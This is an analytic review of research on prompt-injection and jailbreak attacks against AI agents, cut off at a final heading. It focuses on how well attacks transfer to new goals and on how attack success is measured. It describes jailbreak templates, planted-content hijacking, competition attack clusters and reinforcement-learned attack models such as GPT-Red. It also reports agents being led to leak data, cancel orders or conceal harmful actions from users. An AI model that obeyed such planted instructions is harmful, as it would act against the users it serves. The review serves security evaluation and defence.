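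### One template for eleven kinds of harm

Attacks written in ordinary language can work for a much wider range of goals. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested a single jailbreak template on harmful tasks from 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The user is the attacker in these tests, so they cover jailbreaks, not indirect injection. The researchers varied the wording and detail of 110 basic tasks to make 440. Each task requires the agent to use two to eight simulated tools, usually in a specific order.

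The template came from earlier work on chatbots. The researchers adapted it slightly for agents and tuned it mainly on one example from outside the main test set. They used the same template on every model, with one attempt per task. The harm score in the table is the average credit, including partial credit, for completing the harmful tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, template | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, template |
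|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 72.7 | 48.9 | 13.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5 | 68.7 | 85.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7 | 56.1 | 78.4 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2 | 80.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

This is close to a proper retargeting test, because the researchers settled on the template before applying it to the test tasks. It also covers different kinds of harm, while AdvAgent only swapped one name for another. Scores with the template need to be compared with scores for the plain request. Mistral Large 2 scored 80.5% with the template but slightly higher without it, so its high score can't be attributed to the attack. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the template added 55 percentage points.

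A template tuned mainly on one example worked for many goals, while WebInject's pixels work for only one. This is probably because the template leaves room for any request, and the model can read a new request as easily as the old one. The attacker can write the new goal in ordinary language instead of searching for a way to express it to the model.

The template worked much less well when the agent's instructions changed. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a prompt that told the agent to refuse harmful requests, GPT-4o's harm score under the template fell from 72.7% to 9.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 68.7% to 29.4%. Mistral Large 2's score barely changed. However, they had tuned the template without the extra prompt, and they point out that more work might produce one that works despite it. Similarly, AdvAgent's texts worked much better with a new target than in a new position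 on the page.

All of these models are now outdated. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) describes a newer test on 176 harmful AgentHarm requests. Its method rewrites requests using scenarios that had worked as jailbreaks in chat, so it reuses a scenario rather than a finished text. The improvement was concentrated in one family of tasks but also appeared in others. An attack can therefore work for several kinds of harm but much better for one of them, and an average score would hide that difference.

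### New goals in a government test

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published a set of tests of indirect prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. CAISI started from AgentDojo, where each scenario pairs a harmless user task with a malicious task for the attacker. It added its own scenarios and developed new attack methods with the UK AI Security Institute.

The new goals were more serious than most of the examples so far. *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, from the software company Weights & Biases, lists them as running an attacker's code on a remote machine, copying data out of a database and sending phishing messages automatically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the older attacks fairly well but was more vulnerable to the newly designed ones.

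That higher success rate is for new attacks, so it doesn't show how well an old attack works for a new goal. Researchers could use the test environment to answer this question because it lets them choose the attack method and the malicious task separately. They could take the attacks that worked for one malicious task, switch them to each of the others and count the failures. The institute released its extended version of the environment as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so others can run this comparison on newer models.

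### Two public competitions

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran two large public competitions with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Both produced thousands of successful attacks for many goals, though neither tested retargeting.

Most of the successful attacks in the competition behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* were specific to one behaviour and one model. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools and a harmful behaviour that participants had to bring about, either as the agent's user or through planted content.

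Dziemian and colleagues published the results of the other competition in March 2026. Its 41 scenarios comprised 18 with agents using specialised tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents operating a computer through its screen. Participants could only attack through planted content. In most scenarios, they had to get the agent to carry out the harmful action without revealing this in its final reply to the user.

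The participants knew more than a real attacker usually would. They could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause. The harmful actions were also related to what the agent was already doing. For example, participants had to get an agent that was sorting a user's emails to mark an important one as read. The results therefore don't show whether an attack would carry over to a goal unrelated to the agent's task.

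To find attacks that worked for several goals, both teams turned each successful text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They linked pairs of texts whose similarity was above a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. In the 2025 competition, the threshold was 0.9 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and only attacks on different behaviours could be linked. The researchers singled out clusters that covered at least five behaviours and two models.

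Dziemian and colleagues used a looser threshold of 0.8 and required at least three scenarios. They found five clusters:

| Type of attack | Submissions | Scenarios | Models | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| False claim of new rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Formatting that imitates authority | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| False behaviour settings | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless opening | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

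In the largest cluster, one person got nearly the same text to work in about half of the scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. These scenarios required different actions, so the attack could do much more than replace one product with another.

Such attacks were rare. The five clusters contain 117 submissions, or 1.4% of the competition's 8,648 successes. The researchers don't specify whether they searched all of these successes or only their curated set of 2,679, which would make the share 4.4%. The largest cluster has 63 submissions, which cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models. The participant may have failed at the rest or never tried them.

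Some evidence also suggests that the two parts of an attack are not fully independent. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts by strategy and listed the three most successful strategies for each of the three types of agent. Only one strategy appeared on more than one list. They suggest that this is because attackers want different things from different types of agent. A way of gaining compliance may work well when the goal is to send an email but badly when the goal is to run a command.

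### Why similar attacks are weaker evidence than a planned test

A cluster contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often a text failed. If a text worked in 21 scenarios, the participant may have tried it only in those 21, which would mean excellent controllability, or in all 41, which would mean much less. The participant may also have needed dozens of attempts to adapt the text to each new goal, in which case much of the work went into retargeting. In a planned test, researchers avoid these problems by choosing the attacks and new goals in advance and counting every failure.

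Participants also chose where to attack, and since they were competing for prizes, someone with a promising template would naturally try it first where it seemed most likely to work. Dziemian and colleagues warn that they found the clusters after the fact, and that participants may have arrived at similar texts because they knew the same techniques.

Grouping attacks by similarity could also make controllable attacks look rarer than they are. If an attack is a long passage followed by a short request, changing the request hardly affects the overall meaning, so both versions end up in the same cluster. But the request is most of the meaning of a one-sentence attack. The similarity between a sentence written to sell kettles and the same sentence adapted to leak an address may fall below the threshold, even if the switch worked perfectly. The method is therefore better at finding long templates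 than short attacks that are just as easy to steer.

Some of the missing information probably still exists, because the organisers of the later competition recorded every attempt, including the failures, and shared the full data with the UK and US government institutes. Someone with access could look for failed attempts that used the same template as the largest cluster. This would give a rough failure rate, though the competition was not a planned test, since participants chose their own goals.

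*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* comes close to measuring this for a single attack, which has a blank for the harmful request. The attack worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These percentages are out of all the behaviours tested, including those where the attack failed, which the clusters leave out.

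The researchers picked this attack as an example of a universal one, so a typical attack would presumably do worse. They also don't report how many of the same behaviours each model would have carried out after a plain request. That number can be high, as it was for Mistral Large 2 in AgentHarm, and without it we can't tell how much of the 58% was due to the attack.

The rates are still far below AdvAgent's 98.5%, partly because AdvAgent's figure counts only attacks that had already worked for their first target. The template was tested on behaviours as different as leaking medical records and overcharging for insulin, including many for which perhaps no version of it had ever worked.

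## Can an attack model be given any goal?

If a template works for only half of an attacker's goals, the attacker can have an attack model write new text for the rest. For example, if our seller had such a model and wanted to switch from selling kettles to collecting five-star reviews, the seller would type in the new goal and wait for the model to write the new text.

The attack model receives the goal along with a description of the situation. Let $T$ be the user's task, $x$ the page or email that the attacker can alter, and $g$ the goal. The attack model $\pi$ then writes a text $p$:

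$$p \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, x, g)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the model picks its text at random, so two identical requests usually produce different texts. To retarget, the attacker replaces $g$ and asks again. The model writes the new attack without using the earlier one, whereas AdvAgent's function $D$ edited an attack that already worked.

Most of the cost now comes at the start. Suppose it costs $C$ to train the attack model and $s$ to get a working text from it for each goal, while making an attack without the model costs $m$. For $n$ goals, the attack model is cheaper if $C + ns < nm$, or

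$$n > \frac{C}{m - s}$$

as long as $s$ is smaller than $m$. A seller with two kettles would probably never earn back the training cost. A company that tests every new version of its agents might do so quickly, and for anyone who gets hold of a finished attack model, $C$ is close to zero.

Any language model can take a typed goal as input. Tests need to measure whether the attack model then pursues that goal and whether the victim agent carries it out.

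### An attack model can ignore its goal

Earlier attack models mostly had one broad aim, such as getting any reply that a classifier would mark as toxic. A single broad aim doesn't work for indirect prompt injection, because the same action can be right for one user and wrong for another. For example, buying a particular kettle is wrong only if the user asked the agent for something else.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first had a language model write many goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. They then trained an attack model that saw a goal in its prompt and earned a reward when the answer to that goal's question was yes. They started from a model with no safety training, because an ordinary chat model might refuse to write attacks.

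The attack model was tested on goals kept out of its training, against GPT-4 Turbo, which is now long out of date. It succeeded 2% of the time before training and 32% to 42% of the time after, depending on the training method. The goals were mild, such as making the victim include a link or answer in an odd style, so these figures are weak evidence about actions like sending money. They do show that an attack model can learn something that carries over to goals that weren't in its training. The paper gives no matching figure for the training goals, so it is unclear how much the success rate drops on new ones.

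The same approach went wrong for jailbreaks. Half the reward depended on the stated goal and half on whether OpenAI's moderation system flagged the reply as harmful. The trained attack models succeeded 79% to 89% of the time as judged by the moderation system, but only 3% to 15% of the time as judged by the stated goal. Beutel and colleagues found that the models often elicited whatever the moderation system would flag, largely regardless of the goal in their prompt, so someone who asked for a particular kind of forbidden content would usually have got a different kind. An attack model can therefore have a high ASR and still be very hard to steer, if the ASR counts any harmful result as a success.

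Another difficulty is that an attack model trained against one fixed victim may learn only that victim's quirks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had a single model alternate between attacking and defending, so that each role had to keep adapting to the other. OpenAI used the same idea on a much larger scale for GPT-Red.

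### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. In each round, GPT-Red received a goal, such as sending a user's private data to an outsider, and one place where it could plant text, such as the body of an email. It could try texts on the defender and see how the defender reacted before submitting a final version.

GPT-Red earned a reward if its final text achieved the stated goal and followed the rules about what a real attacker could alter. Causing some other kind of damage earned it nothing, which avoids the problem Beutel and colleagues had with jailbreaks. The defender earned a reward for ignoring the planted instruction and finishing the user's task, so a shopping agent that gave up whenever it read something suspicious would have scored badly, even though nobody could have hijacked it.

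When OpenAI tried this with only one defender, the attack model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it did better by looking for each one's weakness. In an early run, OpenAI trained an attack model against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on each against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer. This is evidence of variety, as OpenAI says, but it also means that an attacker can't rely on a text written for one agent to work against another. The attacker could instead reuse the attack model, which can probe the next agent and write a new text.

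GPT-Red had much better information than our seller. It usually had the user's latest message and the original content it was going to alter. It could also query the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes had a full record of the defender's actions and the probability of each piece of its output. A seller could get some of this by running their own copy of the same shopping agent, but wouldn't know what each customer had asked for.

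Training GPT-Red also took a lot of computing power, about as much as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns from rewards) on one of its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outside researchers can't check the results that follow.

### Unfamiliar scenarios

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on goals and settings it hadn't trained on, using rebuilt scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The victim model was GPT-5.1. On its page about GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

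It is unclear what the 13% measures. The page describes both figures as shares of scenarios, but the paper compares average attack success rates. The human figure seems more likely to be an average over individual attacks, because it would be surprising if hundreds of competitors, working for prizes, had failed to break GPT-5.1 in 87% of the scenarios.

GPT-Red's special training also accounts for only part of its lead over the human red-teamers. OpenAI gave the same scenarios to GPT-5.5, an ordinary model prompted to write attacks. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the red-teamers when it had one attempt and couldn't test its attack first. When it could test attacks on the victim first, it did considerably better than the red-teamers, though still worse than GPT-Red. OpenAI adds that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

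In another test, the two models attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios, always with the goal of stealing data. Both could use what they had learned in earlier scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. This fits the idea that training helps most when the victim is hard to break. Because every goal was data theft, the test doesn't show how either model handles a new kind of harm.

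### The vending machine

The test against the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office is more relevant to this question. GPT-Red got the live agent, built by Andon Labs, to cut a price, order and underprice a new item, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested.

These goals require different actions, so GPT-Red did more than swap one product for another. Changing a price and cancelling an order also harm different people. But there were only three goals, OpenAI chose them, and GPT-Red could practise on a simulation that closely resembled the live agent. If GPT-Red is controllable, the second and third goals should have been easier than the first. We can't tell whether they were, because OpenAI says GPT-Red tested many messages in the simulation but not how many for each goal.

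OpenAI's description of the price attack also includes a small example of retargeting in the narrower sense. GPT-Red found a way to get the agent to cut the price of *any* item to 50 cents. If "any" is literally true, an attacker with the text for one item could target another just by changing the item's name. OpenAI doesn't report trying this across the machine's stock.

### What OpenAI means by "highly controllable"

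OpenAI describes GPT-Red's behaviour as "highly controllable", referring to its finding that GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or general advice about which attack strategy to use. This is control over how the attack works, and it resembles COLD-Attack's control over style more than AdvAgent's control over the target. It therefore doesn't show whether GPT-Red can be given any goal.

The remark also rests on the researchers' impressions from reading GPT-Red's output, without a measured rate. Measuring one would be fairly simple. For example, they could ask for a particular strategy a few hundred times and count how often GPT-Red used it. The evidence about goals is the success rates on unfamiliar scenarios, which are much more informative than the word "controllable".

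### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red to make its other models more robust. It used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 and then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways.

When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the rebuilt competition scenarios, its average attack success rate was below 4%. The 84% against GPT-5.1 may be a share of scenarios rather than an average over attempts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the drop is clearly large. Direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded even less often. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust version of the model, failed on only 0.05% of those GPT-Red wrote.

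The biggest reported improvement was against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, so that it treats planted text as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. They were also direct injections, collected from an attack model that specialised in the technique. The figures describe one way of constructing an attack, whatever the attack's goal. If construction and request are as separable as the research on triggers suggests, training a model to recognise one construction should protect it whatever goal the attacker chooses. Controllability would then help defenders too, although OpenAI doesn't break the results down by goal.

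Results were less impressive in other tests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The company also held back whole collections of scenarios for testing, including all those involving agents that write code. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of attacks in the easiest of these tests and just over 50% in the hardest. OpenAI made the tests hard on purpose by using attacks that had already succeeded, and it notes that grading errors keep any model from a perfect score.

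GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in the set written by human competitors, once OpenAI corrected one grading mistake. But the competitors wrote those attacks for older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6.

These results all come from OpenAI, which made the attack model, the model under attack and most of the tests. The tests with GPT-Red also left out system-level protections, which are safeguards outside the model, such as filters or a requirement that the user approve a payment, so OpenAI expects real attackers to succeed less often. That is plausible for an attacker no better than GPT-Red, but it doesn't help predict what a different attacker could do.

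### Small attack models from university researchers

An attack model can be much smaller than GPT-Red. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, with about four billion parameters, using black-box access to the victims, and released their code. *PISmith* reports that the finished attack model needed fewer queries in total than methods that search for a new attack in every case, as the cost formula predicts when there are many cases.

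The first tests used 13 collections of tasks, such as answering questions about a document. The attack model trained on examples from only one collection. Against a small open model with built-in protection against prompt injection, its attack texts worked 87% of the time on average across all 13. But the goals always came from the same four categories: phishing links, advertising, false claims that the user had lost access, and fake system failures. The tests therefore mainly measured whether the attack model could handle new user tasks.

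For agents, the researchers used AgentDojo. They trained on half of the goals from its simulated office and tested on all of its goals, including the other half of the office goals and those from the bank, travel service and team chat. This table gives the results in per cent. "Within ten tries" means at least one of ten texts worked.

| Victim agent's model | Best fixed template | Attack model, one try | Attack model, within ten tries |
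|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 62 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20 | 64 | 81 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2 | 24 | 38 |

Many of the test goals were new to the attack model, so it must have handled some unfamiliar ones. But the totals in the table combine new goals with those it had trained on, so they would look much the same if the model had done very well on the trained goals and badly on the new ones.

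Adding tasks from another benchmark to the training data raised the attack model's one-try success rate against GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52%. How well an attack model handles different goals therefore seems to depend a good deal on the range of tasks in its training, and a low score may mean that this range was too narrow.

The number of steps may also matter. The method's one-try success rate against GPT-5-nano was 95% on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that tests only one decision by the agent. It fell to 24% on AgentDojo, where the agent must choose the right tool and fill in details such as the recipient and the amount. The comparison is rough because the researchers trained a separate attack model for each benchmark, but it supports the suspicion that AdvAgent's one-step test made attacks look more effective than they would be in practice.

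### Attacks that broke GPT-5.6

In September 2026, some of the same researchers targeted GPT-5.6 in *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). An attack model learns from its successes, and a small model attacking GPT-5.6 has none to learn from. When the researchers trained their attack model directly against two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, its ASR remained at zero. They solved this by training it against less resistant models first.

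The main test was AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 test cases covering work on the software site GitHub, everyday tasks and shopping. The attack model trained only on the GitHub cases. The table gives the final attack model's results in per cent. All columns except the last show results from a single try.

| Victim agent's model | GitHub | Everyday tasks | Shopping | All cases | All cases, within ten tries |
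|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.3 | 75.9 | 51.8 | 69.6 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2 | 17.9 | 7.9 | 18.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 7.3 |

The attack model had practised on Luna and Terra but never on Sol, so the last row shows how well its texts transferred.

The attack model succeeded less often outside the field it was trained on, and the drop was larger against more resistant models. Against Luna, the one-try rate for shopping was about two thirds of the rate for GitHub. Against Terra it was about a quarter, and against Sol less than a tenth. One possible explanation is that almost any competent attack works on a weak model, but attacks on a strong one must suit the situation closely, and the attack model had learned to write such attacks only for GitHub. Shopping agents may also be harder to attack on this benchmark. But against a version of the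 open model Qwen with a recent defence, the attack model did better on everyday tasks (67.4%) than on GitHub (41.4%).

The researchers also tested their attack models on AgentDojo without further training. One that had trained against Luna succeeded against it 41.7% of the time in one try, and the final one succeeded against Terra 10.4% of the time. The untrained attack model never succeeded against either. The success rate against Terra varied widely by setting, from 3.4% in the simulated office to 57.1% in the team chat.

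These tests included new goals, because each field and each benchmark has its own, but the user's task, the tools and the surroundings always changed too. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop from GitHub to shopping came from the new goals. Changing only the goal is the most important case for our seller, whose plans change while the shop and its customers stay the same.

The researchers had only black-box access to the victims, through public interfaces, but the attack model knew the user's task and where its own text would appear. *Climbing the Hill* doesn't report how much money or computing time the work took overall. A university group could afford it, but the researchers say they couldn't afford to train against Sol, which costs considerably more to query than Terra.

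The final attack model's texts also worked on six other models that it had never attacked. Within ten tries, they succeeded in 21.8% of cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 47.3% against GPT-6 Luna and 95.4% against a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. OpenAI found that attacks don't always transfer between defenders, but its attack model could probe a defender and tailor a text to its weaknesses. The smaller model wrote its texts without testing them on the victim, so it had to rely on approaches that work fairly widely.

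### How can both results be right?

OpenAI reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeed less than 4% of the time, while university researchers with a much smaller attack model report 69.6%. Most of this gap may be because the two groups attacked different versions of GPT-5.6. The researchers' 69.6% is for Luna, and their one-try rate for Sol was 2.9%. OpenAI writes only "GPT-5.6" in its paper, but names Sol as the robust version on its web page. If OpenAI's figure is for Sol, the two groups got similar results, although they used different scenarios.

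Differences in how long the models think before answering explain very little. OpenAI tested its models at roughly the high setting, and the university researchers mostly used the middle one. When the university researchers tested Terra at the high setting, the success rate within ten tries fell only from 45.0% to 43.6%.

The number of tries matters more. OpenAI's figure is an average over attempts, while the headline figures in *Climbing the Hill* count a case as broken if any of ten texts works. Switching from the average to the any-of-ten count alone raises Terra's figure from 18.3% to 45.0%.

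The attack models' training also differed. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the later test, GPT-Red could try out texts on GPT-5.6 but had not trained against it. In *Climbing the Hill*, the attack model had the advantage instead, because it trained against the finished versions of Luna and Terra, which could no longer change. Similarly, in OpenAI's own training, later versions of the attack model were generally better at breaking earlier versions of the defender. A low ASR therefore shows that a model can withstand a particular attack model at a particular time, and further training of either model can change the result.

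This makes the 2.9% for Sol less reassuring. In the GitHub cases, the attack model's success rate against Terra rose from 1.9% before it trained against Terra to 29.2% afterwards. The final attack model succeeded against Sol in 7.9% of tries in the same cases, without having trained against it. That model was stronger than the one that began training against Terra, though, and Sol might still be much harder to learn to attack. The researchers think that training against Sol could raise the success rate, but they left that experiment for a larger budget.

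## How should controllability be measured?

Counting ten tries instead of one changed the results for GPT-5.6 a good deal. Such measurement choices matter even more for retargeting, because a switch involves two attacks and either can fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. Many published comparisons don't meet the first condition.

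A full measurement of controllability needs five things, since each can mislead on its own: the retargeting success rate, the overall success rate (which also counts first attempts that failed), the distance between the old and new targets, the number of extra queries each new target takes, and whether the agent completed the whole malicious task.

### Two success rates

The retargeting success rate excludes attacks that never worked, so a method that produces only one working text in a hundred tries scores 100% if that text still works after being switched to a new target.

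The overall rate corrects this but doesn't show whether a method tends to fail on its first target or after a switch. Suppose one method works on its first target 50% of the time and, when it does, still works after a switch 98% of the time. For another method, these rates are reversed. Both have an overall rate of 49%. The first method suits a seller who changes products every week, because a text that works for one product will usually work for the next. The second suits a seller with only one product, because it is more likely to work on the first target.

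A switched attack can also fail by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran unchanged attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had already broken, the lowest success rate was about 50%. Researchers should therefore rerun the unchanged attack alongside the switched one. If the unchanged attack works 60% of the time and the switched one 57% (invented figures), the retargeting rate looks poor, but the switch lowered the success rate by only three percentage points.

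### Distance between targets

An average success rate across different targets can be a poor guide to the rate for any one of them. In CAISI's tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, but much more often for some tasks than for others. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand.

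A retargeting rate averaged over such targets would depend mainly on how many easy ones the researchers included. Separate rates for a new value, a new action and a new kind of harm are more useful. Researchers should also record the number of steps, since the ransom task is both more harmful than the email and much longer.

Grading errors can make distance look more important than it is. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will on average be

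$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The same could happen with two targets if they are graded differently. A program can check which kettle the agent ordered, but a language model may have to judge whether a message counts as harassment.

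### One try or many

Dziemian and colleagues report two ASRs for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. The ASR per attempt was 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts, but the ASR per scenario was 35%, since participants broke the model at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Neither figure can be worked out from the other. With 12,000 attempts spread evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, the expected share of broken scenarios would be

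$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{324} \approx 80\%$$

The real share was less than half of that, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others. CAISI found a similar pattern when it tried each attack 25 times and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25. Some combinations of attack and target evidently fail almost every time, so researchers have to measure the effect of repeated tries directly.

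Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. Many shopping agents will read our seller's page, and the ASR per attempt shows roughly what share of them will buy the wrong kettle. Someone who wants to steal one company's customer database needs only one success, so the ASR per scenario is more relevant, provided the failed attempts don't raise an alarm.

Mixing the two figures can make a weak method look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study of the 2023 model Llama 2 in which one jailbreak was tried 392 times on each request and worked at least once for 89% of the requests. Another jailbreak was tried once on each request and worked for 31%. But a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a smaller version of Llama 2, 50 times each. At least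 one try succeeded for 83% of the requests, not far below the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak, although the two studies used different graders. Likewise, if a switched attack gets 50 tries, the ordinary planted sentence it is compared with should also get 50.

A study can avoid choosing a single number of tries by plotting success against the number of queries, as OpenAI did for an internal attack model. With the same number of queries, that model succeeded in more cases when it could learn from each failure than when it made independent attempts. A study of retargeting could plot one curve for attackers who start with a working attack on another target and another for those who start from nothing.

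### One step or the whole task

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured partial and complete attack success against eight agents on nine simulated websites. When the attack came through a pop-up, agents clicked the planted button or link in 52.4% of runs but completed the attacker's task in only 17.1%. For attacks that used other distracting elements, the figures were 47.0% and 17.8%.

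To judge complete success, the researchers checked the website's own records, such as whether a message had been sent, rather than relying on the agent's report. If the agent undid the harmful change before it finished, the attack counted as a failure. WASP, another benchmark for web agents, also uses two measures. Its intermediate ASR counts any run in which the agent is diverted, while its end-to-end ASR counts only runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task (*Meta-SecAlign*, 2025).

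Whole-task scoring would cover what AdvAgent's one-step test misses, but the score depends on the agent's skill as well as the attack's strength. Without any attack, the agents in ANGLER completed only 61.9% of their users' tasks. If agents get better at using websites, the whole-task ASR could rise even if the attacks stay the same.

It therefore helps to report both scores, along with how often the agent completes the same target when its own user asks for it. The partial score is also somewhat useful as a measure of risk. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent that clicks on the planted link may land on a page the attacker controls, where it can face further attacks.

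### How much does reuse save?

The retargeting rate matters to an attacker mainly because of the work it saves. Suppose a first working attack costs $C$, each attempt to retarget it costs $c$, and a share $q$ of those attempts succeeds. The attacker wants $k$ further targets and makes a new attack from scratch whenever a switch fails. The expected cost is

$$C + kc + k(1-q)C$$

Without reuse, the attacker makes $k + 1$ separate attacks, for a total of $(k+1)C$. The table uses invented values of $C = 100$, $c = 1$ and $k = 20$. Only the 98.5% figure was measured, in AdvAgent's test.

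| Retargeting success rate | Cost with reuse | Cost without reuse | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 150 | 2,100 | 93% |
| 30% | 1,520 | 2,100 | 28% |

The saving from reuse is the difference between the two costs, $k(qC - c)$, so reuse is worthwhile whenever $q$ is greater than $c/C$. That threshold is only 1% here, so trying to switch an attack can be worthwhile even if the switch usually fails.

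A high retargeting rate can also save an attacker very little. If a new attack takes 2 units to build instead of 100, a rate of 98.5% saves about 19 units over 20 targets, compared with 1,950 in the first row of the table. A study that reports $q$ without $C$ and $c$ leaves out most of what an attacker would want to know.

The formula assumes that every target costs the same to reach from scratch and that the attacker can tell when a switch has failed. Our seller might not be able to tell, since they might see only the orders that come in. The formula also assumes that the attacker redoes every failure from scratch, which probably overstates the cost of reuse, since a small edit may fix a failed switch. But the original attack has to keep working throughout. If the developer blocks it after the third target, the attacker has to spend $C$ again, and every attempt adds to the risk of discovery.

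### A fair test

Researchers need to choose the new targets in advance, count every failure, and avoid using those targets when developing the attacks. CAISI separated users' tasks in this way, developing attacks on some tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest older one. A retargeting test needs to separate the attacker's goals in the same way.

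Huang and colleagues have already built much of what such a test would require. Their benchmark, REEF, has 326 malicious goals, ranging from opening a page to completing a transaction. It stores each attack's goal separately from its wording and placement, so researchers could change the goal and hold the rest fixed. Before each run, it also checks that the goal hasn't already been met, so that the attack isn't credited with something that was already true.

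The agent also has to read the planted text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) found that agents could complete a WASP task by posting a standard comment on a reported software problem, without reading the report that contained the attack. The researchers changed the task so that the right comment depended on the report's contents. Without a precaution like this, a switched attack that the agent never saw would count as a failed switch.

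The most important comparison is between the attack and a hand-written sentence whose target researchers change in the same way. *MUZZLE* (2026) compares an automated red-teaming system with a hand-written template. On the same malicious goals, the system succeeded from start to finish 86.7% of the time and the template 20%, but neither figure measures how well an attack works after it is switched to a new target.

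Xu and colleagues already had hand-written attacks whose targets they could have switched. In the ICML version of AdvAgent, one of these methods reached its original targets 45.4% of the time against the GPT-4V agent. The percentages for the four domains are consistent with 250 trials per domain, which would mean that about 450 attacks worked.

A fair test also needs both harmless and harmful targets, and a plain request for each, without the attack, as a baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chat models on the same 264 prompts with and without jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the baseline was already more than half the rate under attack. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, perhaps because they detected the jailbreak.

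Results from one agent may not hold for others. In ANGLER, an attacker that learned from earlier runs did better on average than one that chose attacks at random, given the same number of runs. The improvement was 15.8 percentage points for an agent running on GPT-4o but only 0.6 for one running on Qwen3.7-Flash.

Repeated trials can also change the measured advantage of one attacker over another. In its main results, ANGLER reports an ASR of 14.6% for its adaptive attacker against an agent running on Qwen3-VL, compared with 11.6% for the random attacker. But 14.6% was the highest of three runs of the adaptive attacker, and the other two reached 12.1% and 11.0%. Its average advantage was therefore only about one percentage point, and in one run it had none. The paper reports no repeats for the random attacker.

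### How many attacks are enough?

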